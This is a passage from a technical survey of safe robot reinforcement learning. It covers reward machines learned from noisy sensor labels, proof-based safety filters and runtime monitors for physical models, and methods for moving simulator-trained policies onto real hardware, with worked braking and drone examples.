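Here $k$ is the number of times the example appeared in the samples, and $n_c$ is the number of examples with the same outcome (success, failure or unfinished). Dividing by $n_c$ keeps the many failures early in training from outweighing the few successes. In the coffee example, a machine that accepted "office" alone would contradict the unfinished runs in which the robot visited the office without coffee and nothing happened. ILASP can reach a lower score by leaving the "office" samples unexplained.

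The program generates $k'$ examples from its current machine. A trained policy repeats the same efficient route, so valid but unusual histories become rare in the data, and ILASP could treat them as noise. The program adds the generated examples so that ILASP still takes these histories into account.

Prob-IRM also needs a rule for when to replace the machine, because a single contradictory run may result from a sensor error. After each run, it calculates an error, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability its belief gave to the actual outcome. An average error above 0.6 triggers a search for a new machine. If every run had the same error, this threshold would mean a probability of 55% for the actual outcome. The new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score, and the policy then restarts training from scratch.

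The policy's reward also comes from the belief. At each step, the robot earns the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. A shaping term rewards partial progress:

$$\gamma\,\tilde\Phi(\tilde u_{t+1}) - \tilde\Phi(\tilde u_t), \qquad \tilde\Phi(\tilde u) = \sum_u \tilde u(u)\,\big(|U| - d(u)\big).$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $|U|$ is the number of monitor states and $d(u)$ is the smallest number of transitions from $u$ to success. The shaping depends on the exact form of the machine. The paper's hand-written machine for the coffee task has a direct transition to success if the robot detects coffee and the office at the same moment. Success is therefore one transition away both before and after the robot has coffee, so the shaping term gives no more reward for fetching coffee than for standing still. In the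 experiments, shaping sped up learning on the coffee task but made little difference to final performance.

### Prob-IRM's results

The experiments use three tasks in the office grid and three in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball and must touch moving balls of particular colours. They compare Prob-IRM with Recurrent PPO and ISA, an earlier method that learns reward machines but treats every label as correct. Sensor confidence, the probability that a detection is correct, is set to 100%, 90% or 80%.

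| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Not solved reliably at any level |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Not solved at any level |
| Four places in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | Good without noise, fails with it | Not solved at any level |
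| Three colours in order | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Much slower |
| Three colours, partly ordered | Solved at all levels | Worse with noise | Slower, but solved eventually |
| Four colours in order | Solved at all levels | Fails even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM generally performed almost as well as an agent given a correct, hand-written machine, though it took longer in the office tasks because it first had to learn the machine. The weaker result on the four-place task at 80% came from one especially difficult set of maps.

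The comparison with ISA is better evidence about noise than the comparison with Recurrent PPO. Recurrent PPO failed on the office tasks even with perfect labels, so noise cannot explain its failures there. It also had no reward machine from which to calculate a shaping reward. ISA usually learned the task without noise and got worse with it, which is the pattern to expect if treating every label as correct is the problem. (The paper attributes ISA's failure on the four-colour task to a search that ran out of time.)

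The noise in the main tests was milder than "80%" suggests. In the paper's coffee example, where 2 of 108 cells contain coffee, a detector needs about 99.5% sensitivity and specificity for 80% of its detections to be correct. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, only 65% of detections are correct, which makes that detector noisier than any sensor in the main tests. In addition, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy in those tests, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where two sensors were.

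With 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each required event has a 0.8 probability of being kept in sampling, only 33% of the sampled histories of a successful five-place run contain all five events. Noise also increased the share of training time spent on ILASP's search. On the four-place task, it averaged 27% at 80% confidence, compared with 0.2% without noise.

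In another test, simple trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors. Their average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the hand-written machine, but neither performed well. I find this the most informative of the noise tests because a robot's labels are likely to come from classifiers of uneven quality.

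Prob-IRM calculates its belief with IBU's formula, so it has the same flaw. The paper acknowledges this with an example in which a robot stays at a coffee machine and receives the same 0.65 reading three times. The belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. According to the paper, this had little effect in the experiments.

One of its own results, however, shows a problem with the formula. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the correct machine did worse than agents with the machine Prob-IRM had learned. In the correct machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office detections accumulated at every step until the belief in success was high enough to end the run early. These probabilities accumulated more slowly in the learned machine. It did better partly because it compensated for an error in the belief calculation,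 so its advantage is not evidence that it described the task more accurately.

### Choosing when to look

If every reading can introduce an error, a robot might do better by taking fewer of them. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) train an agent with two policies, one that chooses movements and one that decides at each step whether to query the detector. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the remaining task. If it doesn't query, it receives an empty reading and the belief stays the same. For example, suppose the instruction is "a then b, or c then d", and there is an 80% chance that event a occurred and a 20% chance that event c did. The belief then gives probability 0.8 to a version that can be completed by b alone and 0.2 to a version that can be completed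 by d alone.

In the main experiment, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid and can complete its task by several routes. One cell contains either event a or event b, and the right next step depends on which event it is. Half the time the agent has an "Expert" detector that is 95% accurate, and half the time it has a "Beginner" that always reports 50% for each event. The agent isn't told which detector it has. A successful run earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.4 if the agent goes through the uncertain cell.

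Following a confident Expert reading therefore earns 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 on average, guessing after a Beginner reading earns 0.7, and a route that avoids the cell's events earns 1. An agent that looks before choosing can average about 1.17, while one that always makes the same choice can average only about 1. To discourage needless queries, the researchers gave every query on an empty cell a 10% chance of ending the task in failure.

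Hatanaka and colleagues report an average return of 1.13 for their agent, which used a learned query policy, and 0.99 for one that queried at every step. Their agent chose the right route in 95% of runs, compared with 65% for the agent that always queried. An agent that kept only the most likely version of the task also averaged 0.99, and it chose the right route in 49% of runs. On tasks longer than those in training, the learned query policy averaged 1.07, compared with 0.91 for querying at every step.

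The differences in route choice are statistically clear, but returns on tasks of the same length as those in training varied too much to compare with the same confidence. The method also did well in a simulated pipe inspection with camera images. In a demonstration, a person acted as the detector and inspected a pipe whenever the query policy triggered a query.

These results show that an agent can learn to avoid queries that carry a risk of failure. The 10% risk was a rule of the experiment and did not come from wrong readings, so the results don't show that fewer readings generally improve a belief. The experiments also left out instructions that a robot can violate. For "achieve" clauses, a robot can reasonably wait to query until it thinks it has arrived. An "ensuring" clause applies at every step, so a robot that chose not to query could hit an obstacle without its belief changing.

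### What the remedies take for granted

All these methods still need reliable information during training. TDM needs the true monitor states as well as the true rewards. Hatanaka and colleagues reward the agent only if the task is complete according to both its belief and the true labels. A simulator can supply all this information.

When TDM is trained in a simulator, its network learns how errors behave in that simulator. Suppose the simulated coffee detector draws a new random error at each step. The network will learn that two detections in the same place make coffee almost certain. But if the real detector mistakes a poster for coffee every time, the second detection adds no evidence. So although TDM handles shared errors better than the other trackers, it can still be overconfident on a real robot if the simulator's pattern of errors is wrong.

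Dewidar and Umili's method learns from the observed rewards, so it needs no labelled data. In small navigation tasks, their agents generally outperformed agents with recurrent networks, most clearly when the task included places to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate negative reward for a violation, which makes it easier to learn what went wrong. A real robot gets that reward only if something detects the violation reliably. The method's belief update has the same step-by-step form as IBU's, so it can also count repeated evidence more than once.

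Prob-IRM needs to know with certainty when and how a run ends, but it doesn't need true labels or a true reward at every step. In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration ends the run as a failure, so during training the agent always learns of a violation when it happens, even if its decoration detector is poor. Hatanaka and colleagues likewise assume that the agent detects with certainty any event that ends the task. On a deployed robot, brushing against an obstacle may not end the run, so the robot may not learn of the violation.

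The poster that always triggers the coffee detector is a problem for Prob-IRM too, even though Prob-IRM has access to the outcome of each run. When the robot goes from the poster to the office, its belief that it has succeeded still rises, and so does its reward. The run has not succeeded, and this mismatch may prompt Prob-IRM to search for a new reward machine. But the poster and real coffee both produce the label "coffee", so no reward machine that reads only the labels can tell them apart.

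Prob-IRM also assumes that errors in different detectors are independent. If the coffee and office detectors each give a false alarm on 1% of steps and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same step about once in 10,000 steps. If they share a camera and the same glare sets off both, this could happen as often as once in 100 steps. In the hand-written machine for the coffee task, detecting coffee and the office on the same step leads straight from the start of the task to success.

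## Safety filters built on a model of the world

Better tracking tells a robot more about how far it has got, but it doesn't stop the robot from doing something dangerous. A task monitor influences behaviour through the reward, and a policy that satisfies its specification on 97% of rollouts may still hit the obstacle on some of the others. A safety filter works on individual actions. It sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. (Many papers call it a shield.)

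A safety filter has to intervene before a collision becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop within ten metres, so the filter must brake well before the car gets that close to a wall. Calculating when to brake requires a model of how the car moves. André Platzer and his collaborators have developed filters whose rules come from a mathematical proof about such a model.

### From a proof to a rule

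Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the logic behind these proofs, which he calls differential dynamic logic. The model is a short program in two parts. One part, ctrl, lists what the controller may do. The other, plant, gives the differential equations for how the machine then moves. The safety claim has the form

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

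It means that if the system starts in a state satisfying init, it is in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs of such claims. Its trusted core is under 2,000 lines of code, although the prover uses outside solvers for real arithmetic.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the method with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The same equations describe a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let $g$ be the gap to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $B$ the braking rate, $A$ the acceleration and $T$ the longest time between two decisions. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if

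$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le g.$$

The left-hand side is the distance the car covers while accelerating for a full step, plus the distance it then needs to stop.

The proof depends on finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every round. The invariant here is $v^2/2B \le g$, which means that the car can still stop within the gap. If the car brakes for a time $t$, the gap shrinks by $vt - \tfrac{1}{2}Bt^2$. The stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, to $(v-Bt)^2/2B$, so the condition still holds. If the car accelerates, the controller's rule guarantees the condition at the end of the step. Since a stopping distance is never negative, the gap can't be negative either, so the car has not hit the obstacle.

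The model does not specify which permitted action the controller chooses, so the proof covers every policy that follows the rule, and nobody has to analyse the neural network. Platzer estimates that writing out the policy of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, inside such a model would have required about half a trillion cases.

### The controller monitor and the model monitor

A method called ModelPlex turns the model into two tests that a computer can run while the machine is moving, along with proofs that the tests match the model.

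The controller monitor is the part that filters actions. It checks whether the model permits the proposed action in the current state. For the car, it always allows braking, and allows acceleration when the inequality above holds.

The model monitor asks whether the machine moved as the model predicts. It compares the state before an action with the state after it. If the car braked for a time $t$, the new speed and gap should be

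$$v^+ = v - Bt, \qquad g^+ = g - vt + \tfrac{1}{2}Bt^2 .$$

If they aren't, the proof no longer describes this car.

Platzer explains the need for the second test by joking that renaming the file of a verified bouncing-ball model to "car" does not make any car safer. His ball model also assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so the monitors fail on any real ball even though the safety proof is valid.

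### A slippery road

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m. The model assumes braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a decision every tenth of a second. The car needs 40 m to stop, so the invariant holds. Accelerating for one more step would require a gap of 42.8 m, so the controller monitor would pass even that. But the road is wet, and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². Assume the policy is cautious and brakes at once:

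| | Model (5 m/s²) | Real road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 40 m | 67 m |
| Speed after 0.1 s | 19.5 m/s | 19.7 m/s |
| Outcome | Stops 5 m short of the obstacle | Hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s |

The controller monitor never raises an alarm, because braking is always permitted. The model monitor's first check fails, because the car has slowed by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5. By then the gap is 43 m and the car needs about 65 m to stop. The alarm comes nearly three seconds before the crash, but the car is already braking fully, which is the safest action in the model.

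A faster monitor would not have helped. The car had to start braking at least 67 m away to stop on this road, but its motion while cruising did not depend on tyre grip, so the error became visible only when it braked.

The designer could assume 3 m/s² from the start. The car would then stop safely on the wet road, but on a dry one it would keep 27 m further back than necessary. Much of the later work tries to avoid keeping such a large margin all the time.

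A filter that takes its equations from the training simulator has a further weakness, because it shares the policy's errors. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the policy learns to brake too late and the filter does not correct this.

### Lifting the filter when the model fails

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined both monitors with reinforcement learning in a method they call justified speculative control. At every step, the program runs the model monitor on the last transition. If the transition passes, the agent must choose an action that the controller monitor permits; otherwise, it may choose any action.

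There is an argument for lifting the filter at the moment of danger. The only reason to forbid an action was a proof about the model, and the model has just turned out to be wrong. On the wet road, the best remaining option might be to steer round the obstacle, which a model of straight-line motion does not include. The argument is weaker when the error makes the forbidden action even worse than the model predicted. For example, accelerating is more dangerous if the brakes are weaker than the model assumed.

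Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe, during training as well as afterwards, if the model describes the environment accurately. They tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing it. The learning algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward of each action in each state. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. With 100,000 training steps, the results were:

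| | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without the filter | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts this zero. The filter also increased the number of starting states from which the car followed steadily, but only to about 4% of the total. Mostly, it replaced crashes with falling behind, although according to the paper's text the filtered agent fell behind less often. The unfiltered agent was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from more than 80% of starting states after 100,000 steps.

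In a second experiment, Fulton and Platzer made the model inaccurate by adding a 5% chance that the cars would jump two units closer together. Depending on the length of training, the filtered policies crashed from three to seven starting states, and the unfiltered ones from more than 10,000. They then tried rewarding the agent, whenever the model monitor failed, for returning to states the model describes. With a 50% chance of a jump, this reduced the number of states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. The paper gives single counts with no measure of variation, so the difference could be due to chance.

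These jumps are mild errors, because each lasts a moment and the model usually fits again at the next step, but with weak brakes the model fails every time the car brakes. If a policy keeps choosing to accelerate on the wet road, the filter makes the car brake instead, the model monitor fails, and the next action goes through unchecked. The car then accelerates as the model predicts, so the filter returns and makes it brake again. The car would alternate between braking and accelerating as it approached the obstacle.

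In these experiments the filter was active during training. Platzer also considers adding it only after training, which is simpler, but the policy may then perform poorly because it was trained without the filter. Training with the filter avoids this problem and gives the agent early warning of actions that would lead to trouble later. But the policy may come to rely on the filter's corrections, and it learns nothing about situations the filter keeps it out of.

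### Several models at once

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof, controller monitor and model monitor. An action must pass the controller monitor of every candidate still in the set. After each step, the program discards any candidate whose model monitor failed.

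Suppose the candidate models for the car have braking rates of 3, 5 and 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car must keep a gap of at least 67 m, based on the lowest rate. A tenth of a second of braking is enough to tell the candidates apart, because they predict speed losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. If the car loses 0.5 m/s, only the correct model, with a rate of 5 m/s², remains, and the required gap shrinks to 40 m.

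Their main theorem states that if one of the initial candidates is accurate, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is that the accurate model always predicts correctly, so the program never discards it. Every action the agent takes has therefore passed that model's controller monitor, and that model's safety proof applies to the real system. The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is accurate.

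If none of the candidate models is accurate, the guarantee no longer holds. On an icy road with braking of 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop. It starts braking 67 m from the obstacle, and the first check eliminates all three candidates. The published algorithm then permits every action, because an action counts as safe unless it is unsafe under some remaining model, and no models remain. Even if the car keeps braking, it hits the obstacle at between 11 and 12 m/s.

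The same thing can happen when the car is in no danger. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs only 50 m to stop, and obeying the 3 m/s² model would keep it safe. But that model predicts a loss of 0.3 m/s and the car loses 0.4 m/s, so the program discards the model along with the others. The program would keep a candidate of "at least 3 m/s²" because it allows for a range of outcomes. The designer has to choose candidates loose enough to be true, but looser candidates restrict the car more.

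Fulton and Platzer provide tools for generating candidate models. Each tool changes the differential equations, the controller's rule and the proof together, so that the new model comes with a valid proof. One adds a disturbance to the motion. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and the controller must then stay clear of the whole circle. They also describe a version of the algorithm that looks for informative actions. It would have the car test its brakes while the gap was still long, because braking strength can't be observed until the car brakes. If every wrong candidate can be exposed by a safe action in every state, the probability that a wrong one survives tends to zero.

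They tested the method on cruise control again, multiplying the acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed fixed within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control, which implies that the older method crashed 204 times. This fits the expectation that a lasting error does more harm than a brief jump. However, the true model was among the candidates in these experiments. The results therefore confirm the theorem under its own assumption, but do not show how often a designer's list would include the true model.

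### Bounds that tighten with data

Feng and colleagues replace the list of candidates with unknown quantities and bounds on them. In one of their examples, a train commanded to accelerate at $u$ actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The filter uses a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$, which guarantee a braking rate of at least $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$. A single proof, with the bounds left as symbols, covers every value they might take. As measurements come in, the program tightens the bounds and the filter permits more actions. The method requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

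The measurements are noisy, so any bound from them could be wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of error that the system may use up. Each new bound spends part of it. Suppose the car's designer knows that braking is at least 3 m/s² and measures it with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ measurements average $\bar b$, the true rate is at least

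$$\bar b - \frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Let $\sigma$ be 0.5 m/s² and the average 5 m/s². One measurement gives a bound of 2.6, which is no use. With 25 measurements the bound is 4.5 and the required gap at 20 m/s falls from 67 m to 44 m. With 100 it falls to 42 m.

A learned policy decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must decide before seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could learn to keep the favourable measurements and drop the rest. For the same reason, the program never reuses a measurement at a later step.

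According to the main theorem, a run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the whole budget, if the environment fits the specification. Feng and colleagues tested this in four simulated case studies, one of them with two different settings. They compared their adaptive filter with no filter and with a fixed one that kept its initial bounds:

| Case study | Crashes in training without a filter | Return: no filter | Return: adaptive filter | Return: fixed filter |
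|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going repeatedly over one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither filter allowed a crash in training or testing, and the adaptive one recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed one. Some tasks require a filter that learns at run time. In the bridge task, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is, so a filter that never updates its bounds can't let it cross the river. With the adaptive filter, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

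The environments fitted the specifications by design, so the absence of crashes again tests the theorem and the program. On a real road, two parts of the specification look vulnerable. A bound on a constant stays in force after the budget is spent, so a car that learned its braking rate on dry asphalt would still rely on that rate when it reached ice. Feng and colleagues can handle quantities that vary with position, such as the slope of a track, if the designer knows a limit on how fast they vary, but a patch of ice would break most such limits.

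The second vulnerable assumption is that the measurement errors are independent. Averaging removes random noise but not a constant offset. If the true braking rate is 4 m/s² and the sensor always reads 1 m/s² too high, 100 measurements will give a bound of about 4.8 m/s². The filter will then accept a gap of 42 m when the car needs 50 m. The filter consists of a program for updating bounds, a controller monitor and a fallback action. It has no model monitor, so no separate check would reveal the mistake.

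### Filters fed by cameras

All these filters take the robot's position and speed as known. Feng and colleagues allow for noise when they estimate the unknown quantities, but their controller monitor still evaluates its rule on the exact state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a filter that works from images. A neural network finds the objects that matter for safety and passes their positions to a controller monitor. If the monitor rejects an action, the program substitutes a random permitted one. The policy receives the whole image, so only the safety-critical objects need a detector.

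They trained each detector on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. They then compared PPO with and without the filter in four simple two-dimensional environments. Agents without the filter took between about 3,700 and 14,000 unsafe actions in training, while agents with it took none and earned final rewards that were about the same or better. In one environment, hitting an obstacle scatters new rubbish that the agent can collect for reward, much like the cleaning robot that makes a mess first. The filter blocks that strategy without changing the reward.

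The safety theorem assumes that the motion model is correct and that the detector places every object within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its true position. The theorem guarantees safety only with respect to the positions the detector reports, so the designer has to add a margin to the safety condition to protect the real objects. For the car, an error of up to 1 m would raise the required gap from 40 m to 41 m.

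Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That seems plausible for small errors in position, but a detector can also miss an object, and no margin covers an obstacle that isn't in the filter's input. Hunt and colleagues also left out the model monitor, so their filter has no test for whether its model of the motion is wrong.

Noisy sensors make it harder to add a model monitor to a robot. The test for the braking car requires an exact match, so any error in the speedometer would set it off constantly. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and to actuators that don't carry out commands exactly. They prove that their monitoring conditions guarantee safety when a fallback controller takes over after a failed check.

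Tolerance for noise makes wrong models harder to detect. Suppose the speedometer is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, so the difference between two readings can be off by 0.2 m/s. In the first tenth of a second, the model predicts a loss of 0.5 m/s, and a monitor that avoids false alarms must accept any loss from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The wet road produces a loss of 0.3 m/s, which passes. If the monitor only compares each reading with the previous one, weak braking could pass every check until the crash. A monitor that compares each reading with the speed when braking began is certain to detect the problem by the third check, after the car has travelled another 6 m.

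A missed obstacle can also cause an error in the task monitor. If the filter and the labelling function use the same camera, neither accounts for a building that the detector misses. The filter lets the drone fly towards the building, and the monitor records that the drone stayed clear.

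## Moving a trained policy from simulation to hardware

A safety filter can block dangerous actions, but it can't train a policy to complete its task when the real motors burn more fuel than the simulated ones. To make a policy work on hardware, researchers can make the simulator more like the robot or train the policy to cope with the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, in that order.

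### Correcting the simulator or the policy

The most direct method is system identification, which means measuring the robot's physical parameters and entering them in the simulator. An engineer records a run on the robot, replays the same actions in the simulator and compares the two sequences of states. With $\xi$ again standing for the physical parameters, the average squared difference over $T$ steps is

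$$\mathcal E(\xi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Aljalbout and colleagues present this replay error as a quick test of a simulator. An engineer can also search for the simulator parameters that minimize the error.

One flight from x = 5 to the vertical axis would be enough to reveal the error in the drone simulator's fuel coefficient, which is 0.10 instead of 0.15. An accurate gauge would show that the drone used about 1.88 units of fuel, not the simulated 1.25. Fuel readings calculated from the simulator's formula would not reveal the error.

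When a simulator's equations leave something out, tuning its parameters can't fix the problem. Researchers instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real motion and add its output to the simulator as a correction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network that supplied the forces and torques missing from an aerodynamic model of fast quadrotor flight. The correction is reliable only near the recorded motions, and a policy retrained in the corrected simulator may move differently, so some groups alternate between running the policy on the robot and refitting the simulator.

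Human correction changes the policy rather than the simulator. In TRANSIC, a method for robot arms that Jiang, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, a person watches the simulator-trained policy run on the real arm and takes over by remote control when it is about to fail. A second network learns from these interventions and adjusts the original policy's actions. Nobody has to identify which part of the simulated physics was wrong, but the person has to notice the mistake in time, which is easier for a misaligned part than for a falling fuel level. With a task monitor, the person would also have to correct the monitor state, or the network would learn to associate the corrected movement with the wrong stage of the task.

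### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation needs the least from the real robot. Instead of finding the correct parameters, the designer chooses a distribution $\mu$ over possible ones and trains a single policy on simulators drawn from it. Let $p_\theta(\xi)$ be the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ satisfies the specification in simulator $\xi$. Domain randomisation aims for

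$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[p_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

Worst-case training considers only the simulator in which the policy does worst. If $\Xi$ is the set of simulators, it aims for

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ p_\theta(\xi).$$

The two can favour different policies. Suppose there are 100 equally likely simulators:

| | Success in 95 simulators | Success in the other five | Average | Worst case |
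|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Policy B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Domain randomisation selects A and worst-case training selects B. If the real world resembles one of the five, A fails on every flight. A's 95% is better read as the share of drones that would work in a fleet whose differences followed $\mu$. It is not the chance of success on each flight, because a drone keeps the same weight and motors from one flight to the next.

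Averaging across simulators is riskier when training uses a monitor's numerical score. In the drone's round trip, suppose that 95 simulators have a fuel coefficient of 0.10 and five have 0.15. A drone that flies to the exact centres of both targets scores 1 in the 95 but runs out of fuel in the five, for an average of at least 0.92. A drone that stops about half a unit short of each centre scores about 0.52 in all 100. Training on the average score therefore favours the longer route, even though only the shorter one satisfies the specification in every simulator. Counting only whether each run passes, or maximising the lowest score, would favour the shorter route.

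Worst-case training cannot separate good policies from bad ones if any simulator makes the task impossible. If a single simulator had a coefficient of 0.20, even the route using the least fuel would need 7.3 units, and the tank holds 7. Every policy's lowest success probability would then be zero, so all policies would score the same. Researchers often approximate the worst case by training a second agent to disturb the first, but this protects the policy only against the kinds of disturbance the second agent can produce.

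Domain randomisation tolerates rare failures, but it has worked well in practice. In Muratore and colleagues' tests on two laboratory machines, policies trained with randomisation mostly transferred, while those trained in a single simulator almost always failed. Aljalbout and colleagues say the method also contributed to dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and a drone that raced at champion level.

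### How wide should the range be?

A wider range is more likely to include the real robot, but one policy must then suit more environments. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that this can make some loss of performance unavoidable. Suppose a car may be on a dry road or a wet one, and its policy cannot tell which. At some point, continuing is better by at least $\delta$ on the dry road, and braking is better by at least $\delta$ on the wet one. A policy that continues with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ on the dry road and $p\delta$ on the wet one, so at least one of these losses is $\delta/2$ or more. Further training doesn't lower this bound, because the policy still cannot tell which road it is on.

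Randomising too much can also stop the policy from learning. Da and colleagues report that varying many features heavily can destabilise training. A common remedy is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. Another is to choose the range from recordings of the real robot, which makes the method more dependent on real data.

Widening the range of simulated parameters does not expose a policy to an effect that every simulator omits. A designer could vary the drone's mass, drag and motor strength across a million simulators, but if each simulated battery delivers full power until it is empty, the policy never experiences a loss of power late in a flight. Its average and worst-case success rates in simulation could both be 100%, and the real drone could still come down short of its target. Varying other parameters can sometimes compensate, if their effects resemble the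 missing one closely enough. For instance, training with weaker motors throughout a flight would encourage the policy to leave a margin that also helps when a real battery loses power.

### Label errors in training

Varying the simulator's physics during training leaves the labels perfect if the simulator still calculates the predicates from the true state, so a policy trained with a task monitor also needs practice with labels that are wrong or late.

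Da and colleagues describe training that adds noise of varying strength to a policy's observations. Designers can treat predicates similarly by giving each simulator its own delay and its own rates of false and missed detections. Some errors should also persist from step to step, as when the detector always mistakes the poster for coffee. Prob-IRM trains with label errors, but only at fixed, known rates.

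Delays matter most for safety clauses. SPECTRL's robot can move one unit per step in each coordinate, so a range reading that is two steps old can overstate the distance to the obstacle by two units, which is the obstacle's width. A policy trained with varying delays can learn to slow down or keep further from the obstacle.

The noisy labels should update only the monitor state that the policy receives. A second monitor should calculate the reward from the true labels. If both monitors used the noisy labels, the policy could again earn reward by setting off a faulty detector.

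The designer can also occasionally put the monitor in the wrong state during training, so that the policy learns to recover. This should work for a missed arrival, where the policy can learn to stay inside the target or return to it, but it can't fully solve false arrivals. Suppose the drone is at (5, 7.6) and its monitor is in the "fly to p" state. The drone may have visited q and be on its way home, or a false reading may have advanced the monitor too early. The policy can receive the same inputs in both cases, so it can't learn to distinguish them, however long it trains. The policy needs a memory of earlier readings, a belief over monitor states, or a monitor with a transition back to the previous stage.

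### Adapting during deployment

A robot can avoid some of the compromises of a single cautious policy by identifying the dynamics of its environment. Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method, trains an encoder in simulation, where the true physical parameters are available. The encoder condenses the dynamics into a few numbers, which the policy uses as an extra input on the robot.

Han and Feng combine an encoder of this kind with an adjustable level of caution. Their framework treats safety as a limit on cost, a second signal that rises when the robot does something dangerous. At deployment it works as follows:

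1. The encoder takes recorded transitions, each with its reward and cost, and outputs an estimate $\hat z$ of the environment.
2. The trained policy proposes an action based on the robot's state and $\hat z$.
3. Another network predicts the whole distribution of future costs for that action. The program averages only the worst part of it, as set by the risk level $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.9$, this is the worst 10% of outcomes.
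4. If this average exceeds the limit, the program shifts the action towards a safer one. A higher $\eta$ allows a larger shift.
5. As transitions accumulate and the estimate improves, the program lowers $\eta$ and the robot becomes less cautious.

The safety argument starts from the policy without extra caution. Let $d$ be the cost limit, $\epsilon(N)$ the expected error of the estimate after $N$ real transitions, and $L_c$ a bound on how fast the expected cost can change with the estimate. The expected cost is then at most

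$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

If the extra caution at risk level $\eta$ lowers the expected cost by $\Delta_c(\eta)$, the robot stays within the limit when

$$\Delta_c(\eta) \ge L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

For example, with $L_c = 4$ and an estimation error of 0.5, the robot must be cautious enough to reduce its expected cost by 2. Once the error falls to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4 is enough.

The theorem assumes that the real environment lies within the range used in training and stays the same during deployment. It also assumes that the trained policy respects the limit throughout that range, that cost changes smoothly from one environment to another, and that the estimate converges to the right value. It doesn't cover a sudden change from dry road to ice, which Han and Feng leave to future work.

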